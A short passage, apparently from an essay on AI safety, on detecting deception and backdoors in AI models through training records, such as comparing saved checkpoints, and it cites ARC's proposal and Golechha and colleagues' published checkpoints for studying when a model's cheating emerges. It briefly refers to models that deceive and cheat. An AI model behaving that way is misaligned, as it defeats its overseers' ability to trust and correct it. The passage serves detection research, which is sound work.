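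A developer can also use evidence from the training process. ARC suggests that records of training might make deception detectable even when the finished network is too obscure to analyse, just as a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily recognize the backdoored circuit in the theorem. The developer could, for example, save versions of the model throughout training and compare the final model with each of them. Golechha and colleagues have published checkpoints of their models, so researchers could test whether the outputs start to diverge before the cheating becomes obvious.
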